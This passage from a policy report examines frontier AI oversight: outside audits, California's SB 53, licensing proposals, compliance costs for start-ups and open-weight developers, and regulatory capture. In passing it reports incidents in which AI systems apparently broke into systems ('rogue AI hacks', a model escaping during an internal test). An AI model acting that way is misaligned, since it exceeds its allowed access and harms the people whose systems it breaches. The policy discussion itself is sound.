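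Defenders reply that assessors can state what they did and did not check. Brundage and colleagues want each report to include its scope, level of assurance and assumptions, and want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. For example, a finding might hold only while the model has no internet access. This would help officials and large customers, who have staff to read the conditions. Everyone else would probably benefit more from a short list of the serious dangers the assessor did not examine than from a certificate. Legislators can also specify in law that passing an audit does not limit a developer's liability.

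### California's year without compulsory audits

California's SB 53 relies on disclosure, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. A July 2025 draft would have added yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the final law left them out.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. AI changes so fast that rules written early may be wrong, but waiting may allow serious harm, so the law tries to produce evidence for better rules. Because companies have much of the expertise, it lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the details, and officials check their claims. The report calls this a critical first step but says California needs stronger outside assessment and fuller information about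 serious incidents. One member of the report's writing group has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

Little of the evidence that SB 53 should produce is public yet. The state will start publishing anonymised summaries of incident reports only in 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. One baseline from before the law took effect is a Stanford University group's study of 13 companies, which found that only three regularly reported incidents (CalMatters, 2025).

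The clearest result so far is a failure of California's SB 53. State officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's threshold for a compulsory report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which opposed California's safety legislation in 2024, has since asked the state to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are in training or testing (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

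The disclosure rules also have a gap. Developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk, but the law sets no standard for how well they must manage it, so a company with weak precautions can comply by describing them accurately.

Whistleblowers could fill some of these gaps, because employees may see a problem before any assessor does. But Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group that SB 53 protects. In November 2026, an expert panel appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state also protect contractors and former employees. That could help people at outside testing firms such as Irregular, whose misconfigured tests led to several of the break-ins.

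Researchers who test public models without an invitation also want protection from lawsuits. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that many speakers at a workshop that year supported this legal safe harbour. The researcher Deb Raji added that companies face little accountability for what audits find, which protecting the auditors would not change.

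California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on private verifiers and auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September. The state must publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the auditor register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Newsom's panel recommended going further, with compulsory independent testing, incident reports within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. The state would license the auditors and might assign them to developers. Developers would still not need a licence to release a model.

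### Whether leverage requires a licence

Supporters of licensing say a regulator needs the power to impose large losses. Suppose a repair would cost a developer $100 million. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a company that cared only about money might prefer to pay the fine. If officials could withdraw permission for a model that earns $30 million a day, four days off the market would cost more than the repair. American developers have never needed such permission, so their record provides no evidence of how well this works.

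Tom Wheeler, who led the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, doubts that licensing would make AI companies more accountable. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he draws on his experience with more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. Broadcasters' licences carried conditions meant to promote fairness and a diversity of voices, but the industry got many of them weakened or removed. Wheeler concludes that the licences came to protect their holders' businesses more than the public. This is one regulator's judgement of one industry, but it suggests that a power to withdraw a licence achieves little if the regulator stops insisting on its conditions.

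Wheeler would keep two parts of Altman's 2023 proposal, the safety standards and the new federal agency, and drop the licence. Government, industry and civil society would develop the standards together. The agency would approve and enforce them for every AI provider, including small companies that build on open-source models. The standards would cover a product's effects and leave its design to the maker, as building codes do when they require a house to withstand an earthquake.

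Wheeler's favourite example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet FCC limits on radio signals. FCC rules generally require makers to show that such devices comply before selling them, although makers of simple devices can often vouch for their own. Elmo therefore had to pass a check before sale, much as a certified model would. Broadcasting licences are scarce because only so many stations can share the airwaves, but any toy that meets the FCC's limits can go on sale. Legislators could likewise make an AI licence available to any developer that meets the standard.

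Standards for effects also work best when the effect is easy to measure before it does much harm. An engineer can measure a toy's radio signal in a laboratory, but nobody can safely measure how many people a model would help to start an epidemic. Wheeler was more concerned with more immediate problems such as fraud and discrimination, where his approach looks stronger. For catastrophic risks, an agency would also have to set standards for precautions and decide how to respond to developers that ignore them.

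### When someone must be able to stop a model

Many failures can be corrected without stopping a model, provided that somebody finds them early and the developer responds.

| Failure | What can help without a licence or audit | What an audit adds | When only a power to stop the model is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer breaks its own published rule | A whistleblower's report, then a fine | A routine comparison of rules and records | It is about to release a dangerous model and refuses to wait |
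| A developer's rules are too weak | Minimum standards set by law | An adequacy assessment | It refuses to improve them and the danger is serious |
| A model escapes during an internal test | An incident report, if the law requires one | A check that monitoring works | The developer continues testing without repairs |
| A released model injures customers | Lawsuits and insurance | Evidence of what the developer knew | Injuries continue while the case is in court |
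| A developer plans to publish a dangerous open-weight model | Warnings from staff or outside researchers | An earlier and better-informed warning | Always, if the developer ignores the warnings, and only before publication |

Fines and lawsuits can deter a developer that expects to survive and pay for the damage. They are much weaker when the harm could exceed everything the company owns, or when its managers believe the assessor is wrong. In those cases, someone outside the company must be able to overrule it.

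A government can stop a dangerous practice without a licensing system. A judge can order a company to stop, but lawsuits can be slow to start, and California filed its suit four months after the Hugging Face attack. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would be faster, but only if officials had already learned of the danger from an audit or an incident report.

Requiring a licence to release a model gives officials time to look for dangers that nobody has reported, but it also delays harmless models. If developers release 20 models a year and one is dangerous, a 30-day wait delays 19 harmless models to give officials a chance to stop the dangerous one.

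## How compliance costs and delay affect competition

While a new model waits 30 days for approval, an established company can keep selling its previous one, but a start-up with no other product earns nothing. The same audit fee is also a smaller share of revenue for a company with billions of dollars in sales. Identical rules can therefore favour large firms even if nobody intends them to. How much they reduce competition depends on the size of the compliance costs and on how many new firms could reach the frontier without the rules.

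### Fixed costs, delay and uncertainty

Much of the cost of an outside check is a *fixed cost*, which stays roughly the same however large the company is. A developer has to write a safety framework, keep records and answer the assessor's questions whether it has 200 employees or 20,000.

The table below uses an assumed cost of $10 million a year for every developer subject to outside audits under the July FRONTIER Act. This figure is deliberately high, especially for the middle tier, which needs a yearly compliance audit but no IVO. The bill measures spending and revenue over 36 months, so the table shows its thresholds divided by three to give annual amounts.

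| Developer | AI spending a year | $10 million as a share of spending | Revenue a year | $10 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the audit thresholds | Varies | No audit cost | Varies | No audit cost |
| At the floor of the middle tier | $333 million | 3% | $17 million | 60% |
| At the floor of the top tier | $3.3 billion | 0.3% | $1.7 billion | 0.6% |

A laboratory that only just qualifies for the middle tier would pay for the audit mostly with its investors' money, because it spends far more than it earns. A laboratory approaching the revenue threshold might still postpone some sales to avoid the audit, but this would hardly be worthwhile if the audit cost $600,000, the top of the range that Brundage and colleagues give for a limited audit, because that is less than 4 percent of its revenue.

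Delay uses up a new firm's capital. A start-up that has $300 million and spends $30 million a month can last ten months. If it has to wait six months for permission to release its first model, it has four months left to win customers or raise more money. In the meantime, customers who might have tried its model may build their software around an incumbent's model and find it expensive to replace. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a theoretical paper, draws on earlier research showing that such switching costs give suppliers power over their existing customers. It adds that compliance costs can reinforce concentration.

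Uncertainty about approval can deter investment in new laboratories more than a known compliance cost does. For example, an investor might be deciding whether to put $500 million into a new laboratory with a 40 percent chance of returning $1.5 billion. The expected return is $600 million, so the investment is worth making, even with a known compliance cost of $10 million. But if there is also a 25 percent chance that officials will refuse to approve the finished model, the expected return falls to $450 million and the investor stays out.

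American developers faced this kind of uncertainty in June 2026, when the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend access to its newest models and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. In *What Should Be Done*, Hyperdimensional complained that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get permission. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the richest laboratories in the world, could survive that wait, but an investor in a smaller laboratory facing the same restrictions could not have known how long they would last.

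### What an audit might cost

Few real figures exist for the cost of auditing a frontier developer, because hardly anyone has done it. The most detailed estimate, from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), covers one of the strictest drafts of the law, which would have required internal tests, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system.

The think tank assumed that a developer would need five extra employees for at least three months, at San Francisco salaries, and would fail its first outside evaluation and pay for a second. On those assumptions, compliance would cost about €820,000 for a model trained with 10^24 operations and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26. Because the larger model would require about 33 times as much investment, its compliance costs would equal only 0.07 percent of that investment, compared with 1.34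 percent for the smaller model.

These percentages probably understate the burden on a small developer. The Future Society, which used them to argue for stricter rules, counted the full purchase price of the chips as part of the investment, but a developer that rents chips invests much less. Compliance costs of €820,000, or roughly $900,000, would have added about 16 percent to the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run, which used about 3 × 10^24 operations.

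The estimate of €101,000 to €410,000 for the outside evaluation alone also assumed a mature market with routine procedures, which does not exist yet. Brundage and colleagues give higher figures, even for a limited audit. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls estimates of AI compliance costs "notoriously unreliable", and the differences between these figures support that.

The assessor's fee is only part of the cost. A small developer would struggle to match the $400,000 of free model use that OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators.

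Assessors may be able to save money by choosing a different mix of resources. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying each network's size, its access to a model's internals and the number of queries it could make. More queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access in measuring how differently a model treated two groups of people, but access was decisive in detecting a developer that had replaced a model's real answers.

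In some audits, but not all, a developer worried about revealing its secrets could therefore offer more questions and computing instead of deeper access. Goyal and colleagues did not price these resources and used small classifiers for both tasks, so the savings for a frontier model are unknown.

### Evidence from websites and medical devices

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts what companies may do with personal data, gives some idea of how customers respond to a new legal risk. The EU began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) tracked which outside suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used throughout 2018 for services such as advertising and counting visitors.

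One week after enforcement began, the websites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers, and concentration in the supplier market had risen by 17 percent. Sites were more likely to keep their largest suppliers, and companies owned by Google and Facebook gained the most. By the end of 2018, supplier use and overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels, but advertising, the category regulators examined most closely, was still 6.3 percent more concentrated than before.

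The later recovery is hard to interpret because the industry was growing anyway, and Johnson and colleagues had no good comparison group of websites unaffected by the law. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying.

A bank choosing an AI model might similarly prefer a famous supplier if it fears legal trouble. But the GDPR applied to suppliers of all sizes, while the FRONTIER Act's audits would apply only to large developers. Replacing an AI model inside a product also usually takes longer than removing an advertising supplier from a website, so any shift towards large developers might appear and reverse more slowly.

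Medical devices offer closer evidence on delay. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek American approval for a new type of high-risk device waited 7.2 months (34 percent) longer than the companies that followed. She estimated that this delay cost at least 7 percent of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Small firms were less likely to go first, which is consistent with their being unable to afford the wait, though they may have had other reasons.

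The pioneers in AI are mostly the large laboratories. If approval worked as it did for devices, OpenAI or Anthropic would often bear the extra wait, and later firms would follow a settled procedure. Stern's result is therefore weaker evidence of entrenchment in AI than it first seems, except for a small laboratory with an unusual design. The length of the wait is more worrying, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A new firm's model could be out of date before it got through an extra seven months of review.

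The benefits of a strict test can also outweigh the loss of the products it keeps out. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) compared the European and US markets from 2004 to 2013 for coronary stents, small tubes that hold the heart's arteries open. European certifiers required evidence that a stent was safe. The FDA also required evidence that it worked, which often meant running a large trial.

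European doctors could choose among 39 stents on average, compared with 11 for American doctors. Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States 10 months after Europe. But the 81 percent of European stents that never reached the United States accounted for only 23 percent of the stents that European doctors used, so Americans lost less than the number of missing products suggests.

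In return, doctors got better information. Published trials of FDA-approved stents averaged 1,313 patients, compared with 280 for stents sold only in Europe. European doctors used a stent more, and more steadily, while it was in American trials, but their use of stents outside those trials showed neither change. In Grennan and Town's economic model, the American requirements were statistically indistinguishable from the best possible policy, and Europe would have gained from more testing.

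That conclusion depends on what regulators can learn from a trial, and AI has no equivalent trial for catastrophic risk. Both regions also required evidence of safety, so the comparison shows the value of testing whether a product works, not whether it is safe. Grennan and Town found that regulators could require less testing before sale if doctors could learn more from stents already in use. This result does apply to AI, since monitoring released models could likewise shorten the wait for approval.

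Relaxing the rules can bring in many new firms. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) examined established types of medical device that the FDA had moved to less strict categories. When devices left the strictest category, the number of firms entering for the first time rose tenfold relative to similar devices. Small and inexperienced firms increased their innovation most, and Rogers found no significant rise in serious injuries or deaths. Industry estimates put the average cost of approval at $75 million in the strictest category and $24 million in the next one.

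The FDA had years of experience with these devices before it relaxed the rules, and nobody has comparable experience with a new frontier model. Rogers' findings are a good reason to stop supervising models once they have become ordinary, but they are little help in deciding how to treat the most capable ones.

### Rival frontier laboratories

Few firms could train a frontier model even without regulation. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that new firms struggle to get enough data and computing power, and that only a few companies can afford the most expensive training. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. That averages about $52 billion a year. A $10 million audit would be about 0.02 percent of that annual spending, so a company that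 can raise that much will not stay out of the market because of an audit.

Some new companies can still enter the market, and each one matters more when there are so few competitors. DeepSeek and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were founded in 2023 and had models close to the best within about two years. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 training operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful in mid-2026. One company can produce many of those models, so the number of competitors would grow more slowly.

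A yearly audit adds little to a rival laboratory's expenses, but a long wait for approval does it serious harm. The July FRONTIER Act would probably have little effect on rival laboratories because it lets developers release models without waiting for an assessor. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so it could harm them more if reviews were slow.

Making audits cheaper would leave the main barriers in place. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new federal agency that would require safety testing and encourage competition in AI and related markets. Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe, interviewed in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, suggests competition rules and requirements that different companies' systems work together. These measures could reduce switching costs, which an audit scheme cannot do.

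### Start-ups that build on models

Instead of training frontier models, most AI start-ups pay for access to someone else's model and build a product on it, such as a program that drafts contracts. Audit costs would affect them mainly by raising the price of that access, and the increase would be small. If a developer that only just qualifies for the top tier passed on the whole $10 million, its prices would rise by about 0.6 percent. A start-up that spends $1 million a year on access would pay about $6,000 more.

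A suspension could hurt start-ups much more. A provisional order under the July bill can last 45 days, during which a start-up that depends on one model may have nothing to sell. The start-up could make its product work with several models, but that takes engineers' time.

Start-ups that retrain open-weight models might have duties of their own. According to the summary from Lori Trahan's office, both the original training and any later "substantial modification" count towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. The summary does not make clear whether a start-up that substantially modifies another company's frontier model has itself "trained" one. If so, the start-up would have the bill's basic reporting duties, but it would need audits only if it also passed the revenue and spending thresholds. The Under Secretary could remove much of this uncertainty by giving examples in the rules.

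Legislators could instead put the safety duties on the firms that adapt models for particular uses. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), an economic modelling paper, warns that placing all the requirements on these firms might burden small ones and reduce the use of AI. Such firms would also pay for checks that the model's developer could do better.

Losing these start-ups could also make models less safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents another economic model, in which firms that build on an AI model bear some of the costs when it fails, so they will pay more for a safer one. Competition among these firms generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. Audits and fines also increase that investment, but they reduce the profits from using AI and might slow its adoption.

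### Open-weight developers

An open-weight developer has more trouble recovering the cost of an audit because it gives its main product away. It may earn money by running the model for customers, but other companies can download the same model and offer that service without paying for the audit.

A developer that publishes a model's parameters could not meet some licence conditions, such as monitoring or withdrawing downloaded copies, however much it spent. A licence that required either would in effect ban publishing the parameters of any model it covered. Some people would support a ban for the most dangerous models, but legislators should decide on one openly rather than impose it through a rule on monitoring.

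Consumers have an interest in how approval rules affect open-weight models, because these models limit what closed developers can charge. Von Thun says OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper alternatives. A three-month wait for approval would nearly double open-weight models' four-month lag behind closed models if it applied only to open-weight models, or if closed developers got through review much faster.

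If foreign developers ignored the rules, American open-weight developers would bear the compliance costs alone, and customers could download the foreign models instead. In his Brookings essay, Wheeler compares unlicensed AI with pirate radio. While he led the FCC, it shut down a station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He sees open models as a useful way around the dominance of large companies, but also as a large gap in any licensing scheme.

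Many open-weight developers would fall outside the July FRONTIER Act, at least for now, because models such as DeepSeek's V3 are far below its computing threshold.

### When a certificate helps a newcomer

Outside checks can also help new firms compete, because a new developer lacks an established firm's reputation and has to persuade customers that its product is safe. Rogers cites earlier work by Carpenter and others for the view that regulation can encourage entry by increasing public confidence in new products.

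Suppose a hospital is choosing between a famous developer and an unknown one. It believes the famous firm's model has a 1 percent chance each year of a fault that would cost the hospital $10 million, and the unknown firm's model has a 5 percent chance. The unknown firm would have to charge $400,000 a year less to win the contract. If trusted certificates lowered those estimates to 0.5 and 1.5 percent, a $100,000 discount would be enough. The unknown firm could then charge each such customer $300,000 more a year, so 34 customers would cover the cost of a $10 million assessment within a year.

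The stent study offers some support, because doctors used a product more as trials reduced their uncertainty about it. Brundage and colleagues likewise expect audits to encourage investment in AI and its use in high-stakes work. The GDPR evidence is less encouraging, since websites facing a new legal risk preferred the largest suppliers. But those websites had no trusted certificate to show which small suppliers were safe, so the two findings are compatible.

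A certificate will probably help a newcomer most with risks that fall on the customer, such as leaks of patients' records, and less with risks to other people. The assessor must also be willing to give an unknown firm a bad report, or customers will continue to rely on reputation.

Small developers need a way to apply for a certificate even when the law does not require one. California's new scheme for private verifiers could provide that. However, if large customers insist on certificates, a voluntary scheme becomes compulsory in practice. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI. This would help a certified newcomer, but it could exclude one that cannot afford the audit.

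### Ways to reduce the burden

Exempting small developers is the simplest remedy, and the tiers in the FRONTIER Act already largely do this. But under these tiers, a company's duties increase suddenly when it crosses a threshold. A scheme could instead begin with a short, cheap audit and require more as the developer's spending rose. That would also give officials some information about small developers, which a complete exemption would not.

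Publishing clear standards may be the cheapest way to shorten delays. Stern studied nine types of medical device for which the FDA had published guidance on what an application should contain and how officials would judge it. *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, from the Smith School of Business, reports that approval times for later entrants fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months. An AI regulator could publish its criteria and procedures while keeping the test questions secret. The July bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks. Publishing the methods in each IVO's approved plan would also let a growing company estimate the cost before it had to hire one.

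A fixed deadline for approval protects a start-up only if the regulator faces consequences for missing it. If models are approved automatically when the deadline passes, an understaffed agency will let some through unexamined, but if they are refused automatically, the start-up is no better off. A compromise would let the developer sell to a limited number of customers after the deadline, though this would not work for open-weight models.

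Deadlines can also make officials hurry. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that medicines the FDA approved just before its deadlines went on to have more safety problems than other medicines. FDA staff disputed the data.

Governments could pay for the assessments, but taxpayers may object to subsidising companies that can raise a billion dollars. Charging developers in proportion to their AI spending would avoid this objection. If one developer spends $333 million a year on AI and another spends $10 billion, and each assessment costs $10 million, the smaller would pay about $650,000 and the larger about $19.4 million. The smaller developer's cost would fall from 3 percent of its AI spending to 0.2 percent.

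These measures would help little if there were too few assessors. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece that supports national rules, warns that a shortage of inspectors can have the same effect as a ban. Its test for the rules is whether a new laboratory can understand its obligations, budget for them and meet them before its capital runs out.

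Under an approval regime, the queue for assessment could grow quickly. If the projection of 30 models by 2027 and 200 by 2030 is right, developers will add an average of about 57 a year. Three assessors that each handled two models at a time, and took three months over each, could finish only 24 a year. Large developers might then reserve assessors' time long in advance, leaving newcomers to wait. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a shortage of assessors would delay assessments but not releases, so it would harm new firms less than under an approval regime but expose the public to more risk.

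The Government Accountability Office's yearly review of the assessor market could detect such a shortage, especially if it compared waiting times and fees for new and established developers. But a yearly review may come too late for a start-up with enough money for ten months. The Under Secretary could collect the same figures every month and reserve some of the assessors' time for new developers when they were waiting longer than established ones.

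## How influence and undisclosed rules can favour established firms

Besides bearing costs and delays more easily, large firms can lobby for rules that suit them, and officials can show them rules that their rivals have not seen. People have suspected AI developers of such lobbying since Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023. Unequal access to rules became a public dispute in August 2026, when the White House finished a framework for reviewing frontier models but did not publish it.

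### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves, and that it works mainly for their benefit. He expected any industry with enough political power to use that power to keep out new firms. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a new major airline start since Congress created it in 1938.

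Firms have an advantage in contests over rules because each firm has much more at stake than each customer. Suppose a rule raises the price of AI services by $1 a year for each of 300 million people, and brings five developers $60 million each. A developer can spend $10 million on lobbying for the rule and still gain $50 million. A customer who spends an afternoon opposing it gives up time worth more than $1.

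Most people who accuse AI companies of capture mean Stigler's version, according to Wei, Ezell and colleagues in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a paper from a 2024 conference on AI and ethics. But firms can also capture policy by weakening rules or persuading officials not to enforce them.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote the comparison of AI with medicines, and David Moss of Harvard Business School set a demanding standard for proving capture. Someone who alleges it should first say what policy would serve the public, in enough detail for others to dispute it. They should then show that actual policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it. Showing only that a rule benefits a large company does not meet this standard.

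Regulatory capture also varies in severity. Repeal makes sense when the public would be better off with no regulation. If industry influence has made a rule less useful but no worse than having none, reformers do better to repair it.

### How developers influence AI policy

Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024 and counted how many of their 17 interviews mentioned each channel of influence. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most did not think American AI policy had been captured, but most of them worried that industry would bring about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition.

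One of those three thought developers had no reason yet to build barriers against rivals, because they had not turned their models into successful products. That argument has since weakened. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Anthropic had made a profit for two quarters in a row, and the company listed its shares in November. Another expert thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run costs a billion dollars, and this is still a good argument when the rivals are frontier laboratories.

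The interviews show what a small group of well-placed people noticed. They cannot show how much the influence changed any law.

*Lobbying* came up in 13 interviews. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, industry had hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. That year, 77 percent of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry. Many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private, and trade associations generally lobbied against any rules for general-purpose AI. A chief executive's essay in favour of regulation is therefore weak evidence of what the company's lobbyists ask for.

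Developers also have *expertise and information* that officials lack. If a developer says a test takes three months, an agency without its own testers cannot tell whether two weeks would be enough. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. But officials who refuse to consult developers may write unworkable rules.

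*Staff moving between government and industry* can carry influence with them. Two experts mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI start-up Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU AI Act that would have helped the company. The experts disagreed about how much staff moves mattered in American AI policy in early 2024, but some expected more such moves once there were rules to interpret, because firms would value the people who wrote the rules.

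A ban on hiring from industry would have drawbacks too. Earlier in 2026 the Trump administration hired a former employee of both OpenAI and Anthropic to run CAISI, the government's testing centre, then fired him within days, according to Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Ball wrote in June that nobody he knew in the administration had any experience of frontier AI.

*Agenda-setting*, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, and other developers followed. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act now require similar frameworks. Lawmakers had a good reason to start from something companies had already tried, but the former staffer warned that large companies may want the law to copy their existing practices so that they don't have to spend any more while their competitors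 have to catch up.

The White House accord could have the same effect. Officials met its six signatories on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. If Congress later makes those standards compulsory, other developers will have to follow rules that six large companies wrote.

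### Whether large developers want to block their rivals

Common Dreams judged Amodei's proposal the most detailed from any head of a large developer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that transparency laws and similar measures were no longer enough. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he called for mandatory testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

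On 30 November he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out five principles for legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the compulsory tests. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use after a defined administrative process. Developers, like the third-party assessors, might in effect need a licence.

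Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Its members fund it, the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it, and a firm generally has to join before it can deal with the public. An AI version could pay higher salaries than a government agency can. It could also let established developers influence the rules for admitting new ones.

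OpenAI opposed California's safety bill in 2024, but after the Hugging Face break-in it asked the state to strengthen the law that had followed that bill. The company may have learned from the accident, or it may have decided that rules were coming anyway and wanted a say in them.

Critics suspect that such proposals serve the companies making them. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that established AI firms often write their own rules because lawmakers lack expertise and turn to them for help. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, has also warned of regulatory capture. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*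 (2026).

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative site, makes a more specific accusation against Anthropic. It claims that outside auditing would give power to organisations with personal and financial ties to the company, but it doesn't support much of what it says about these ties. Still, conflict-of-interest rules could reasonably cover how assessors are funded. Karpf argues more carefully that, even if Amodei's fears are genuine, he runs the company that is winning the AI race, and such companies should not be left to regulate themselves.

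Others think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Zvi Mowshowitz supports the proposal to test and audit models, but doubts that either would constrain developers much. He also expects, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that a developer could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without taking it seriously.

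### Why motive does not settle the matter

The fact that someone profits from a safety rule doesn't show whether the rule is justified. A garage owner who campaigns for compulsory brake inspections may want more customers, but the inspections may still save lives. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people who support a rule on moral grounds and people who profit from it. The phrase refers to American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and which helped bootleggers by closing their legal competitors.

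Sincere supporters of regulation can also propose bad rules. Opponents have interests too, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture made by companies and investors with money at stake. Judging motives is less useful than examining what a provision would do and whether a less restrictive one would protect the public equally well.

| Provision | How it could favour an established firm | A public reason for it | What would suggest self-dealing |
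|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for models already on sale | Only new models have to pass the tests | Hospitals may depend on an old model | The exemption never ends |
| Limit on the number of licences | A safe newcomer can still be refused | Officials can supervise only so many firms | The limit stays when supervision gets easier |
| Compulsory use of one firm's tool or test | Rivals have to buy from a competitor | The tool may be the best available | The law excludes tools that work as well |
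| Developers' seats on the licensing body | Firms vote on their competitors' applications | Developers know the technology | They vote on individual cases instead of only advising on tests |
| Immunity from lawsuits for licence holders | Unlicensed rivals face risks that licensed firms avoid | More firms may accept oversight | The immunity covers carelessness |
| Ban on stricter state laws | One weak rule replaces several strong ones | A single set of rules is cheaper to follow | The federal rule is weaker than the state laws it replaces |

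Amodei's proposal does fairly well by these measures. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability. A company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for either. The proposal would also restrict training and internal use, which matters most to the companies with the strongest unreleased models, including Anthropic.

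Some of Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic commercially. He wants tighter export controls and stronger measures against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. Both would make it harder for competitors to catch up. There is also a security reason to limit distillation, since a distilled copy may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. A narrow rule against deceptive mass copying would be easier to defend on security grounds than a general ban on learning from a competitor's published outputs.

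Anthropic also asks for a law that would require more of it than it plans to do voluntarily. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for the law. A sincere company could reasonably do the same, though cynics may call it hypocrisy, because a company that waited alone would fall behind, whereas a law would make its rivals wait too.

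### How a voluntary review became compulsory in practice

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, then suggested a licence like the FDA's approval of medicines, but the technology industry and other parts of the White House objected, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

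The White House prepared a milder executive order instead and invited technology executives to watch the president sign it in late May, but cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand. Phone calls from David Sacks, the White House's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and other technology leaders reportedly led to the cancellation, according to Lawfare. Critics of the draft feared that it would slow American developers in their race with China, and that a voluntary review would become a licence in practice.

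Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, twelve days later on 2 June. The draft had given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some industry officials had wanted 14. The final order allowed up to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

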